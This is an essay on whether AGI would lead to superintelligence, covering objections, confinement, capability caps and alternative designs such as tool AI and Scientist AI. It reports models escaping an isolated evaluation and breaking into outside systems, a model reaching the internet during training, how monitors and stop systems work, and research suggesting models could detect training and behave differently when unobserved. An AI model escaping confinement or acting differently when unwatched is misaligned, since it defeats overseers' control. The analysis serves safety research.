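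Eighteen copies may also be less useful than eighteen researchers. In the discussion of their paper, a critic told Kirk-Giannini and Davidson that human colleagues bring different ideas and training, while copies are identical. One of the two replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. A company that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for less able ones, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as Ava. The critic accepted this for a few copies but thought a company made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots. Both points seem right, and a developer could address the second by copying several hundred different researchers.

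### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's next objection, which draws on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, is that the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If an AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous but could not speed up the last tenth, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

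This is a good argument against superintelligence arriving within days, but a weak one against the transition itself, since a tenfold speed-up would fit fifty years of research into five. In AI research, the likely bottlenecks are computing power for experiments and the months that each training run takes. Forethought thinks developers could partly work around both, but its paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once each round of improvement could get no shorter.

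Physical limits could in principle stop progress altogether. Thorstad again cites Moore's law as evidence. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push much more energy through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. When he wrote, many forecasters expected the law to fail within the decade, and most of the others thought it had already failed.

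But a limit on transistor size isn't a limit on intelligence. AI progress continued while transistor scaling slowed, because companies bought far more chips and improved their algorithms. Physical limits would prevent superintelligence only if they took effect soon after AI reached the human level. Thorstad argues only that any path will eventually run into some of these limits, and that growth will then slow.

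### Whether ability keeps up with computing power

Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than the computing power used to produce it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that today's computers are 33 million times more intelligent.

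How discouraging a linear rate of improvement is depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in its rating but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chess programs rose from amateur strength to beat the world champion in 1997 and kept improving, and no person can now beat the best of them. This progress required exponentially more computing power, but the pattern did not change when programs reached the human level.

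So this objection makes an explosion less likely while leaving the transition open for as long as computing power and algorithms keep improving.

### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad uses these points to attack the two best-known arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show how a long series of improvements would go. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. And Turing's computer couldn't design anything, whereas the process can continue only if the ability to design keeps growing.

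Chalmers had already responded to the worry about diminishing returns in his 2012 reply to McDermott. He argued that improving a single method eventually reaches a limit, but a more intelligent designer might find a better method that its makers hadn't thought of. AI research has moved to better methods before, but that is no evidence that such moves will come often enough to overcome diminishing returns.

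Thorstad finds most of Bostrom's reasons plausible but too weak. For instance, an AI might well improve by absorbing the Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". The comparison is a little unfair, since no person has read more than a tiny part of the collection. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be all that is missing, but Thorstad thinks this just restates the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

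The most technical dispute concerns Bostrom's formula, in which the yearly gain in intelligence equals the effort put into improving a system divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. Steady doubling makes each year's gain bigger than the last, so if effort is constant, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. If the system then supplies the effort itself, effort rises as recalcitrance falls, and the formula gives infinite intelligence at a finite date.

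Thorstad replies that the effort put into chip research was not constant but rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that intelligence did not double whenever the number of transistors did. Even with the first correction, Bostrom's formula still produces an intelligence explosion. The formula uses the effort needed to add each further transistor, which fell by a factor of more than 150,000 because transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same period.

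The second correction weakens the case for an explosion more than the first. If intelligence rises by the same amount each time the number of transistors doubles, each gain has taken more effort than the last. Recalcitrance has therefore been rising, and the formula no longer predicts an explosion. It could still predict one if the extra transistors ran more copies of the system, because total effort would then grow even if no copy became more intelligent. But the formula can't settle the question until someone defines a unit of intelligence.

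### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Many critics think nobody can measure intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this difficulty among Walsh's main objections to the singularity. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from ten million. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Training a system on more examples could therefore make it better at nearly everything without making it any more intelligent.

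Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devised would be so human-centred that it would distort what it measured. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a machine that far surpassed humans on it would still be enormously important.

The objection discredits much of the arithmetic behind predictions of an intelligence explosion, but it is a weaker argument against superintelligence, which can be defined by results. Judges can establish that one system beats every team of experts at designing drugs and proving theorems without putting a number on its intelligence, much as they can rank decathletes without a theory of athleticism.

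If mental abilities are largely separate, AI could become vastly superhuman in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but remain mediocre at work where feedback is slow or vague. Such an AI might transform the world without ever becoming superintelligent, in the sense of being far better than people at almost every mental task.

### Benthall on prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, avoids the problem of general intelligence by studying one ability. An AI needs to predict well in order to do almost anything else, including hacking computers and manipulating people, so if prediction is hard to improve, an explosion is unlikely. Benthall models an ideal predictor with Bayes's rule:

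P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is how probable the hypothesis seemed before the data came in, and P(H | D) is how probable it should seem afterwards. P(D | H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how likely the data was overall.

An AI could try to improve its predictions by rewriting itself, but Benthall finds a limit to each way of doing so. It can make its calculations more accurate, but only until they are exact. It can make them faster, up to the maximum its hardware allows. It can't sensibly choose a better prior, because any good reason for the change would have to come from data, and using data is ordinary learning. It can also look for better data, but that requires interacting with the outside world, which it can't do just by rewriting itself.

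These limits exist, but they may be very far away. Exact Bayesian calculation is much too slow for most real problems, so practical systems must approximate, and nobody knows how much better the approximations could get. An AI that designs a successor can give it a better starting point by building in what it has learned. AlphaZero generated its own training data by playing against itself, though few activities outside board games allow that.

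Benthall concedes that the argument isn't decisive and that better hardware and data could still bring large gains. AI companies spend most of their money on hardware and data. The argument is therefore evidence against a machine becoming superintelligent just by thinking about its own code, but it hardly applies when an industry keeps supplying its machines with more chips and data.

### AI as normal technology

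The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative to the view that AGI would lead to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly without becoming a new kind of being. They reject a fast takeoff, but they describe the essay as stating a worldview and do not try to answer every argument for superintelligence.

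*AI as Normal Technology* calls "intelligence" and "superintelligence" "slippery concepts" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). It divides intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. The paper attributes human power much more to the use of tools than to raw intelligence, and argues that AI, as another tool, should make people more powerful too. It expects people and organisations to stay in control, and directing AI to become a growing share of human work.

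This is mainly an argument about danger. A machine that far exceeded people at every mental task would still be superintelligent even if people kept control of the money, the factories and the off switch. The distinction doesn't affect whether superintelligence can exist unless the people it must outperform may use AI themselves. Genewein and colleagues' definition rules this out, because it limits the human experts to the technology of 2010.

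Their other main argument is that technology spreads slowly. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation. A large gap separates the model from a product people can rely on. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor developed the point in a September 2025 companion guide, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. According to daily.dev's summary, they argue that AI's effects depend more on how people adopt it than on what it can do, and that putting it to real use takes time even when everyone can try it at once.

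Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than the models do, but a weaker reason to expect the models themselves to stop improving. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but AI developers can use a new model as soon as it is ready and train the next one without waiting for the hospital. Slow adoption could still hold developers back indirectly by reducing the income that pays for more computing power.

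Their position may also leave room for AGI. In an interview discussed in the post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan describes a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI systems that act as oracles. The post's author doubts that "normal technology" is the right name for machines that can think so much like people. If Narayanan expects such machines, he disagrees with believers in superintelligence more about pace and control than about how capable AI can become.

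### How slow progress could become no progress

Most of these objections concern the speed of progress, but together they could mean that AGI stops short of superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence lies five equal steps of ability above AGI, and each step takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. Five steps would then require a 100,000-fold increase, which would take five years at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

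Effective compute has grown recently through higher spending, better algorithms and better hardware, and doubters see reasons why each could falter. Investors could lose patience if AI spreads through the economy as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still rise about 4.5-fold a year, and the five steps would take nearly eight years. If researchers also ran out of better algorithms, leaving only the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware, the steps would take about 28 years. If hardware then stopped improving too, the remaining steps would never happen.

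AI could stop short of superintelligence without a barrier at the human level if money, ideas and hardware ran out before the last step. The more steps there are, the more likely that becomes. However, nobody has shown that all three will run out, and the number of steps is invented.

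## Preventing it by confining the system or capping its abilities

According to step 6 of the argument, the transition can be stopped only if people bound AI systems or design them differently. Taken literally, this is false, because a defeater such as a nuclear war, a shortage of money or electricity, or a government ban would also stop it. The transition would also stop if ability leveled off by itself.

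The claim is easier to defend in a narrower form. If superintelligence is within reach, and developers intend to keep using and improving AGI, limits and new designs are the main options left. Nobody would start a war or wait for a shortage to prevent superintelligence, and a ban on building anything more capable than today's systems amounts to a capability cap. Most of the older literature on limits is about restricting a system's contact with the world rather than its intelligence.

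### The leakproof singularity

In a 2009 talk, Chalmers proposed that developers create AI inside simulated worlds. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he expected evolution in an accelerated virtual environment to be the most plausible and safest route to superintelligence, because people could control its effects. The designers would choose the laws of the simulated world so that the systems inside could not escape. These systems could then design better successors, perhaps for many generations, while people watched and decided whether the results were benign enough to release.

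This plan is meant to prevent a superintelligence from acting on the outside world before anyone has examined it. It does not prevent one from developing inside the simulation.

By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a truly leakproof singularity, in which no information leaves the simulated world that contains the system, is "impossible, or at least pointless". A system is useful to people only if it affects them, and they must at least be able to observe it, which lets information out. If the makers seal the simulated world completely, the system can't cure a disease, and they can't even learn whether it is benign. If they let information out, the system can influence their decision about whether to release it. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape under those conditions would almost certainly succeed.

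He also wanted to keep information from getting in. The makers would not talk to the systems or give them any knowledge of humanity, and they would remove as many signs as possible that someone had designed the simulated world. Training a language model breaks this rule, because the model learns from enormous amounts of human writing. A developer following the rule would have to give up the method that produced today's leading systems.

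Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when the systems are at or somewhat above human level. He suggested that the time to decide what to do with them might come when they begin to design systems as intelligent as themselves. If they seemed benign, people could allow limited communication, and later give them physical equipment and access to their own code. If not, people could leave them isolated and slow down the computer. He was reluctant to switch it off, because that would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious.

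A simulated world can also slow the growth of intelligence inside it, because everything in it runs on one host computer. Simulating the physics of a whole world would take a huge amount of computing power. A simpler world with the minds running separately, as in most virtual worlds today, would need less, but systems exploring it would not find their own "brains" there and would have trouble improving them. Chalmers expected these constraints to limit an intelligence explosion as long as computing power was scarce. However, the limit comes from the size of the computer, so confinement in a very large data centre would slow growth much less.

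### Oracles and other controls

An oracle is a less extreme form of confinement. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name and describes a superintelligent system that can act in the world only by answering questions. An oracle resembles the tool AI of the redesign proposals, but it might have goals of its own, and the confinement restricts what it can do to pursue them.

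The fullest study of oracles, AIs confined to answering questions, is *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). They consider physical security, how to check the accuracy of an oracle's answers, and which questions are safe to ask. They also discuss "utility indifference", a way of setting an AI's goals so that it doesn't care whether a particular event happens, such as people switching it off. They judge that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

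An oracle does little to prevent the transition to superintelligence unless its owners also restrict what they ask it. Even if the oracle stayed confined, they could ask it how to build a more capable AI and follow its instructions, and the new system might not be confined.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists four kinds of capability control from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Boxing confines the system. Incentives make the system dependent on rewards that people control, though the system might not trust people to deliver them. Stunting means running it on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

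Stunting is the only one of these methods that limits intelligence directly. A tripwire could also do so if it were set to trigger at a certain level of ability, but that would require a reliable test for that level. Stunting has much the same drawback as a sealed box, since a slow system with poor data is safer largely because it is worse at the work people want from it.

### What the undecidability proof rules out

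Alfonseca and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that containment is impossible, in a 2021 journal paper. The proof relies on Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

His result has a short proof. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and runs the checker on whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so a perfect checker can't exist.

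Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harmfulness would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether program R, given input D, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly if T stops on I.
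4. So Harm could determine whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm can't exist.

For example, T might search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. HaltHarm is then harmful if and only if such a number exists. To classify it correctly, the safety test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists.

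To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The proof is correct, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that always reaches an answer and never approves a harmful program or rejects a harmless one. By the paper's definition, people can contain a machine only if they have a strategy that blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The theorem still allows safeguards that fail this definition because they also block harmless behavior, such as a box that lets nothing out or a cautious checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program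 harmless.

The undecidability result also concerns a single procedure for all programs, whereas a developer needs to know about only one or a few. A particular case can be answerable even though the general problem is undecidable, as Alfonseca and colleagues' comparison with busy beavers illustrates. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians did not know whether about 40 programs with five internal states would ever stop. Alfonseca and colleagues took this as a sign of how much harder it would be to inspect a superintelligence. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that settled all the five-state cases, although the general problem is still undecidable.

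A real computer, unlike the machines in the theorem, has limited memory, and its owner can limit its running time. Whether a program does harm in its first trillion steps is decidable, since in principle one could run it in isolation for that many steps and check. This limits how far the theorem applies to real computers, but it doesn't give engineers a usable method, because such a test would be hopeless in practice for a machine that responds to the whole world.

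Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a desired property, already works for narrow applications such as train scheduling. They argue that it can't be extended to machines that take in the state of the world and work on epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be right, but it is an engineering judgement that doesn't follow from the halting problem. They also point out that the billions of ordinary programs now running on connected computers have no formal guarantee of safety. The theorem applies to those programs too, and people manage their risks with testing, monitoring and partial barriers.

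Alfonseca and colleagues also infer that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They base this on Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, which implies that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. This result also leaves room for good tests of particular systems, but whoever enforces a capability cap will have to rely on such tests, and they can miss things.

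### How OpenAI confines models in training

Confinement is now used in industry. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described its rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which separates research from use by staff and from public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company believes alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Three layers of barriers surround each job, from limits on what the model can access to a boundary around the whole group of computers, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test these barriers. If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, it stops the job and alerts the security staff.

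OpenAI tightened these rules because of two failures. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors nearly all uses of its frontier models, inside and outside the company.

The other failure came on September 20, when a model in training gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added two independent layers of new blocks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents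 probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report published during the pause, quotes the company as expecting to have to "hit pause" again.

These systems were far from superintelligent by any usual definition, so Chalmers was probably too hopeful about the early stages. Still, the September failure was small, and the monitoring caught it quickly, though the response was slow.

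OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. The system works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. But the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. In September, more than two hours passed between the start of the human review and the end of the job, and a faster switch would not have shortened whatever part of that time people spent deciding. The delay also matters more as models get faster, because a model working at a hundred times human speed does nearly an hour of human work in 35 seconds.

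Confinement ends when OpenAI's staff start using a model for their ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and source code, and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, and relies more on alignment and monitoring from then on. The company faces a commercial form of Chalmers's dilemma, because it can keep a model isolated only until it wants the model's help with real work.

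The isolation rules also don't limit a model's ability. A model can become more capable with every week of training inside its barriers, and OpenAI can run as many copies there as its computers allow. The company gives the example of setting 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow.

One of its proposals comes closer to limiting ability. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. If a developer couldn't make the argument, training would stop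 and the model would not become more capable.

### Capability caps

A capability cap can limit a system's skills, its autonomy (how much it may do without a person's approval) or the computing power behind it. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, described a goal of this kind, which he called "humanist superintelligence". He wanted extremely capable systems that work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, stay within set limits and lack a high degree of autonomy. Despite the name, a machine that surpassed every doctor at diagnosis but could do little else would be too narrow to count as a superintelligence in the usual sense.

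Chalmers briefly considered systems with limited abilities in 2010, then set them aside. He doubted that they were feasible, because the best path to intelligence might be through general intelligence. He also thought the approach "likely to be unstable in the long run", since somebody would eventually build AI with the full range of human abilities, if only by emulating a brain. He did see a case for building limited systems first, as a step towards less limited ones. His argument that caps would not last does not show that a cap would fail on the systems it covered.

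In November 2026 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that there is reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold.

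In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) calls this a "way of saying there are no limits." That is too harsh, because a threshold would hold for as long as nobody could meet its conditions. But the proposal would regulate how quickly developers reach superintelligence while still permitting them to reach it. A ceiling defined relative to people could also rise because of the systems it is supposed to limit, if people become more capable mainly by using AI.

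Any cap needs a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one that month based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability p to each fragment (or token) that actually comes next, and its loss is the average of −log p over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, if the loss is computed with natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

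OpenAI measures a model's loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7, 2.1 and 2.0, so a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they meet a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

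The scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. A limit of 0.9 would stop only the second developer, although neither model is better. Measuring loss per character on a common text would remove this problem, but each company currently tests on its own private code.

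Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a more serious difficulty on December 4. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and later training can add much more ability. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan argued that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements" besides perplexity, and it would need them to account for the ability added by later training.

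Even if each system's abilities were accurately capped, its owner could run more copies and run them faster, so a large group of capped systems might still do the work of a superintelligence. To prevent that, a cap would have to cover all the computing power a developer uses to run its models. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to both the number of copies and their speed, so a developer with enough for 100,000 copies at human speed could instead run 1,000 copies at a hundred times human speed, if the hardware allowed it. A ceiling on the total would limit both number and speed, but it would have to keep coming down, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power each copy needs.

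## Preventing it by building AI differently

Some proposals change the kind of AI developers build rather than capping how much it can do. They usually leave out the goals, the freedom to act or the breadth that would make a capable program an independent agent. Most of these proposals were meant to keep AI under control, and only some were meant to prevent superintelligence. A design can therefore work as intended and still allow AGI to become superintelligent.

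### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for assuming that any AGI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints that part of his critique. His model for a safer AI is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. It plans routes far better than the driver can, but it would not trick them, because it has no goal of getting them to take a particular road.

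Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an agent by what each does after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool summarises the result for a person, including the likely consequences and other good options, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the instruction to execute. *Tools versus agents*, a short post, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering that finds two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. On Karnofsky's definitions, a tool would list both and a person would reject the first, but an agent might carry out the first if it scored higher.

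The safety of this design depends on the person reading the list. Most dangerous plans would be harder to recognise than that one. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a summary might also leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky classed Karnofsky's proposal as a kind of planning oracle. He also objected that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to learn and which possible answers to consider. Karnofsky found this objection vague, because ordinary software already searches through huge numbers of possibilities without acting on any of them. He is right about a single calculation such as finding a route, but it is less clear that he is right about a system that works on a problem for weeks and must keep deciding what to investigate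 next.

Karnofsky did not propose tool AI as a way to prevent superintelligence. He thought a tool could go through several rounds of self-improvement, stopping after a set number or at a chosen "intelligence threshold", and that the result would be another tool. The threshold could be set at any level, even far above human ability. His design lets people stop at each round but doesn't require them to. A programmer could also easily turn the tool into an agent by writing a loop that carries out its top suggestion, reports the result and requests the next suggestion.

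### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed many limited tools rather than the one very capable tool Karnofsky imagined. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task, and one of the tasks is to develop new services, so the collection can grow to cover almost anything people want done. A company looking for a vaccine might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules, a third to predict side effects and a fourth to criticise the other three, while its staff choose the objective and approve the result.

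Drexler's model has no single general agent with goals of its own. It does include agents, but only as products for particular jobs. The services can have broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, may need to know a great deal about the world to translate well, even though it only translates text. Drexler therefore limits the range of tasks a system performs, not how much it knows.

Drexler expects the services, taken together, to become superintelligent, and he considers the automation of AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. The improvement would happen across a network of separate systems instead of inside one machine that rewrites itself. Genewein and colleagues' definition allows a group of AIs to count as a superintelligence, so Drexler's services would together qualify even if each one was narrow.

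He disputes that anyone would need a superintelligent agent. He argues that by the time developers could easily build one that modified itself, services would already do everything useful it could do, and people could use those services to deal with a dangerous agent. But he warns that the services could also help someone build such an agent, and says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a large system of services need more study. A network whose members assign each other work might pursue an objective that none of them has individually.

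Events have only partly matched Drexler's picture. The leading systems of 2026 are general models, and a single model may write software, prove theorems and operate a computer. A defender can fairly reply that a general model becomes a bounded service whenever somebody gives it one limited job and checks the result. But that limit comes from how people use the model, and the next user can remove it.

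### Scientist AI

The most developed design of this kind is Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and a winner of the Turing Award, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but is meant to have no goals, and it can only report probabilities.

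It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. In simplified form, the probability of an answer Y to a question X, given data D, is:

P(Y | X, D) = the sum, over all theories T, of P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

P(T | D) is the probability of a theory given the data, and P(Y | X, T) is how probable the answer would be if that theory were true. Simpler theories start out more probable, because each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its initial probability. A theory ten bits longer than another therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable.

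Suppose two theories explain the data equally well and are equally simple. One gives a new drug a 60% chance of causing organ failure, and the other gives it a 0% chance. The formula averages the two and gives 30%. An ordinary neural network could fit the data just as well by learning only the second theory, and it would then rate the drug as safe. Averaging lets the system express its uncertainty, which matters if people use it to veto dangerous actions. Averaging over every possible theory is impossible in practice, so a neural network has to approximate the result. As of early 2025, researchers had tested the methods favoured by Bengio and colleagues only on theories from particular fields, using networks far smaller than the leading models.

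Scientist AI would also learn from text differently. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would record that a certain person wrote the sentence, and treat whether it is true as a separate, unobserved fact that may help explain why they wrote it. Users could then ask whether the claim is true rather than what a person would say about it. This approach is meant to keep the system from absorbing human motives too, because it would treat an author's wish to survive at any cost as evidence about that author rather than as an example to imitate.

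The third feature is what LawZero calls consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. A forecaster rewarded for long-run accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable, or to make self-fulfilling forecasts, as a prediction about an election could be. Scientist AI learns only from a fixed set of data, and developers are not even allowed to choose between two versions based on which performs better after release. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for any long-term plan to develop.

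### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider harms that would require a predictor to give many false reassurances that fit together. They add a guardrail, which uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that is too likely to cause harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would still carry more than an acceptable risk. Their central result is:

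probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they sort all possible predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band when predictors are drawn at random, as they are before training begins. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

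The case for a small R is that a harmful scheme needs many coordinated errors. Suppose a scheme works only if the predictor underestimates the danger on each of thirty questions, and independent random errors go in that direction half the time. All thirty would do so about once in a billion tries. But errors with a common cause are much more likely to occur together, and a single hidden goal could produce all thirty.

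Bengio and colleagues reply that even a predictor with a hidden goal would have to show that rare pattern, whatever its cause, and that training doesn't directly reward it. The argument therefore depends mostly on C. Good predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them easily because the objective rewards accuracy. The safety case holds only if training doesn't make dangerous predictors common as a side effect. Consequence invariance makes this plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C and doesn't prove that real training would respect it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the theorem's assumptions.

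The paper also specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the result, says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor.

Another LawZero project shows why the organisation wants to remove hidden goals instead of relying on tests to find them. Its researchers gave language models a text and disturbed their internal activity at one sentence, either by blanking out part of that activity or by adding random noise to it. Models from three families could easily identify the sentence, often without a mistake. They could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Since developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise afterwards, a model might in principle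 use such signs to detect whether it is in training, and behave differently when it isn't. The experiment tested ordinary language models, so it provides evidence about the problem but not about whether Scientist AI would solve it.

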